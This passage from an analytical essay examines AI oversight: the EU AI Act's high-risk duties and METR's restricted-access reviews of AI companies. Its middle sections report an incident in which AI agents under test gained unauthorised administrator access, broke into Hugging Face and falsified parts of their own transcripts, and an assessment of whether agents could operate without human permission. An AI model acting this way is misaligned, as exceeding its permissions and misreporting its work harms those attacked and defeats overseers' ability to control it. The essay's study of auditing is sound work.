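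The teachers won protection from the scores without receiving an explanation they could use. This remedy is attractive because nobody has to weigh fairness against the vendor's secret, and the vendor loses only one use of its product. But the constitutional right restricts only public bodies, so a private insurer's customer could not invoke it. The remedy also excludes useful information when the secret material is accurate, as some fraud notes surely are.

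### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone sues. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which are mostly defined by a list of uses. The list includes credit scoring and software that evaluates employees, so it would cover both CK's assessment and a European version of the Houston ratings. For insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. An assistant that recommends refusing a claim for a flooded kitchen seems to fall outside the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts software for detecting financial fraud.

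For systems on the list, the provisions that matter most for inspection are these:

| Subject | What the Act requires | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Overseers can interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and have the training and authority to do so | No general right to read restricted items |
| Logs | The system records events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it keep the logs for at least six months | Each company keeps only the logs it controls |
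| Explanation | The organisation using the system explains its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Not for critical infrastructure, or where other law restricts the right |
| Regulators' access | The supplier gives full access to documentation and to training and test data | Source code only if necessary, after other checks have proved insufficient |

The Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would probably not help someone in ZZ's position in future.

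The AI Act's right to an explanation is wider than the GDPR's in that the decision need not be fully automated, so a person would not lose the right because a human signed off on the decision. The decision only has to be based on the system's output and significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and the Act does not specify what happens when the main elements of a decision are secret. The *Dun & Bradstreet* procedure would be an obvious model, though no court has yet confirmed that it applies.

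The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is about the same as Copilot's default, so it does little to help people who complain after that. The Act also specifies little about what most logs must contain. It sets a detailed minimum for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the database searched and the input that produced a match. But an employer's log could satisfy the general rule without preserving the documents its system read.

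Most of these duties have not started. Amendments moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same list, so it may have little practical use before December 2027.

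Under the Act, when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises. The regulator can demand to see it there, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

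## What outside reviewers learned under restricted access

Unlike European regulators, who can demand an AI company's documents by law, outside reviewers of the largest American AI companies have mostly had to ask for access, and have seen only what each company agreed to show them. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two unusually frank accounts of working under these restrictions.

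### Four companies in one report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have done so on a small scale, but could not have made the operation highly robust against security and monitoring.

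To reach that conclusion, METR tested each company's most capable internal model and read its raw chain of thought, the full intermediate reasoning that some vendors show their customers only in summary. The companies also supplied unpublished information about model capabilities, internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. All four received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR sometimes works under worse terms. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication.

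However, any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. A company's absence is weak evidence of bad news, because METR may never have invited it. The same difficulty arises in Dye's model of disclosure, where a silent manager may have nothing to report.

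### What a redaction statement covers

The report opens with a *redaction statement*, in which an outside reviewer tells readers whether anything removed from a report matters to its conclusions. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no company removed anything important to its conclusions.

This is useful because it comes from people who read the removed passages. If a company had cut the main evidence for a finding, METR would have had to describe the cut or change the statement. But the statement covers only part of what a reader might want to know. Let $E$ be all the relevant evidence, $S$ the part the reviewers saw, and $P$ the part they published. Then

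$$E = P \,\cup\, (S \setminus P) \,\cup\, (E \setminus S)$$

The redaction statement describes the evidence that the reviewers saw but could not publish, and gives no information about the evidence they never saw.

Suppose an auditor examines the insurer's assistant. The insurer has refused 1,000 claims and gives her the files on 300 of them. She finds no mistakes. The insurer removes nothing important from her report, and she states this in it. Her statement would be the same whether she drew the 300 files at random or the insurer picked them, but the strength of her evidence would differ. If she drew them at random, she has good evidence that few refusals were wrong, since she would have had only about a 4% chance of missing all the wrong refusals if there were nine among the 1,000. If the insurer picked them, the other 700 refusals could all be wrong.

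Readers also depend on the reviewer's judgement of what is important. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and did not consider particularly relevant. A statement that nothing important was redacted is therefore better evidence about the report's conclusions than about whether omissions made the rest of the report more flattering.

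For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

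METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check METR's reasoning. By disclosing the ambiguity, METR at least warns readers that they are relying heavily on its judgement.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second account concerns one incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could examine.

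| Subject | What the reviewers had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of agents' work | About 1,300, with raw reasoning | OpenAI selected them |
| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main channel | Agents also used other channels |
| The main model involved | No access | OpenAI stated that its own researchers had none either |
| OpenAI's infrastructure data | Datasets on request | No direct access |
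| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Busy with OpenAI's own investigation |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI chose the dates |
| Publication | A private report and a public one | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

Losing access to the main model seriously limited the reviewers, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The reviewers could read what those agents had done but could not change one condition and run them again. That kind of experiment would show whether the fraud note changed the recommendation in the insurance claim.

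OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the review's scope, as were related events before and after the period that OpenAI had described at a security conference.

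The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had and how events unfolded. They did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The report therefore describes one week in July in detail but does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

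Time was another restriction. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work.

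Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The reviewers' agents made errors that took the reviewers some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected one. A model from another company would have been safer, for the same reason that an insurer shouldn't use a copy of its assistant as a cleared reader. But OpenAI might have been unwilling to let a competitor's model read the transcripts.

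OpenAI used its right to redact METR's report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. The statement at the top of the public report lists no problems with redactions "except where explicitly noted", so someone who reads only that statement won't learn about these cuts.

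### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial record of the agents' messages. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of message entries. In their first draft, the reviewers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

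OpenAI invited them back to clear up these questions. Before the second visit, METR proposed a list of broader datasets, but offered to continue without that data if it could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the broader data would take substantial extra time to reconstruct.

On 5 and 6 August, the reviewers learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A search like this is likely to miss activity that the company doesn't yet know about. To estimate how much was missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the set of transcripts were complete, every message would have a matching transcript.

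Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could identify who wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and identified the writers of 25%. Allowing for matches the search missed, the transcripts probably contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

In their second draft, the reviewers warned that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then collected a more complete set of transcripts and replied on 12 August with the results of its own test and another invitation. METR listed what it would need to verify that this set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

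| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% of activity in the main message channel |

The new transcripts came from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message channel, whether or not OpenAI considered its actions suspicious. The reviewers repeated their test and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity in the channel, although gaps within the transcripts reduced the coverage to a bit over 90%. With one failure in 100, the true share could be only slightly above 95%, so this sample alone doesn't quite support "well over".

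The extra data changed the report considerably. All the graphs and most of the analysis use the larger set. The reviewers did not discover until their third visit that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, which they later estimated affected about 7% of the set. OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers found no sign otherwise, but unredacted transcripts can still be inaccurate.

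A clean redaction statement would have been possible at every stage, even when the reviewers had only about 30% of the relevant activity. The reviewers found the gap by comparing the messages with the transcripts. An auditor could test an insurer's files similarly by collecting refusal letters from policyholders and checking whether each claim appears in the files the insurer supplied. This test would be stronger than METR's because the letters would come from outside the insurer, whereas OpenAI supplied both of the records that METR compared.

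### Who set the terms

The obvious criticism is that the companies under review controlled too much of the process. OpenAI chose the dates, held the data, provided the credits and could redact the result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and face possible conflicts of interest. A reader commenting on the four-company report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

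METR largely concedes the point, saying that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced the option of a silent exit as well as smaller decisions. During the OpenAI investigation, the reviewers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions.

METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. It also argues that involving independent researchers early is very valuable, and that OpenAI answered questions openly and shared more data when asked. The four-company exercise gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations did. METR wants future evaluations to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

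This defence is convincing for the claims METR published, since a reviewer who wanted to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have documented the missing 70% in such detail. It is less convincing for what METR left out, because readers know that the relationship influenced some decisions but can't tell which ones.

The two cases show that companies can let outsiders read raw reasoning and unredacted transcripts, and that persistent reviewers can sometimes get a bad dataset replaced. METR's freedom to publish its doubts probably helped, because if OpenAI hadn't replaced the dataset, it would have faced a public report warning that important events might be missing. But all the companies agreed to take part, and a company with a lot to hide would be less likely to agree, so the cases can't show how often companies withhold damaging evidence or what reviewers would find at one that refused. METR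 also led both reviews, so they reveal little about how a less experienced or less trusted organisation would do.

The terms of access can vary within weeks, even for the same reviewers at the same company. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes another exercise at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

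| Review in 2026 | What the company controlled | What METR could disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Its own non-public information | Those METR considered highly relevant |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Sensitive information in a summary | Nothing independently |
| Hugging Face incident, July to August | Any non-public information | Whether important material was missing |
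| Anthropic's research, October | Any non-public information | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them |

### What better access would change

In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The next day, Anthropic announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's.

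Employee-level access would have solved much of the problem with the transcripts. The reviewers could have run their own searches on the first day instead of waiting two weeks for OpenAI to assemble a better set. The main objection is that someone who can search a company's systems can also learn its secrets, and AI companies worry that evaluators' staff might take them to rivals. Even with this kind of access at Anthropic, METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Similar limits in the insurer's office would still keep the legal advice and the other customer's file closed.

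It would help if companies gave a reason each time they refused reviewers access. OpenAI explained that its own researchers could not use the main model either, which gave readers some grounds to think that it had not singled out the reviewers. METR could not verify the explanation, but because it was specific, a regulator or a former employee could later contradict it.

Limiting what a company can redact would protect the published findings. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the hidden material. METR's November assessment describes a broader right to redact any non-public information, so the terms may differ between assessments.

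Even a narrow confidentiality rule could keep reviewers from seeing a lot of relevant evidence. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, if the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is a new training method, a rule protecting only training methods would exclude that evidence.

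Anthropic is also developing three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Levels like these could help readers decide how much assurance a report offers. "We found no problem" is much more reassuring from a reviewer who could search freely and publish without permission than from one who answered a narrow question and needed approval. For the levels to help, every report would have to state its level prominently, and preferably an outside body would assign it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after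 the current review. That may be sensible, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to annoy the company.

### What became of the September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

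By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research three weeks after the announcement.

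Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators are less developed, and one raises a question about the evaluator's independence. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The joint business group makes it harder to be sure that Accenture meets that standard.

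On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements on narrower terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded work.

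In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The agreements are for short pilots that give evaluators no access to the company's internal chat and limit which staff they may speak to. None includes a check of whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The details support this criticism. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and may set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than the survey METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's tests and can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some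 of what it learns.

Apollo's terms are more generous. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports that include a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

These evaluators may learn much less from private interviews with OpenAI's employees if those employees are afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

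Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
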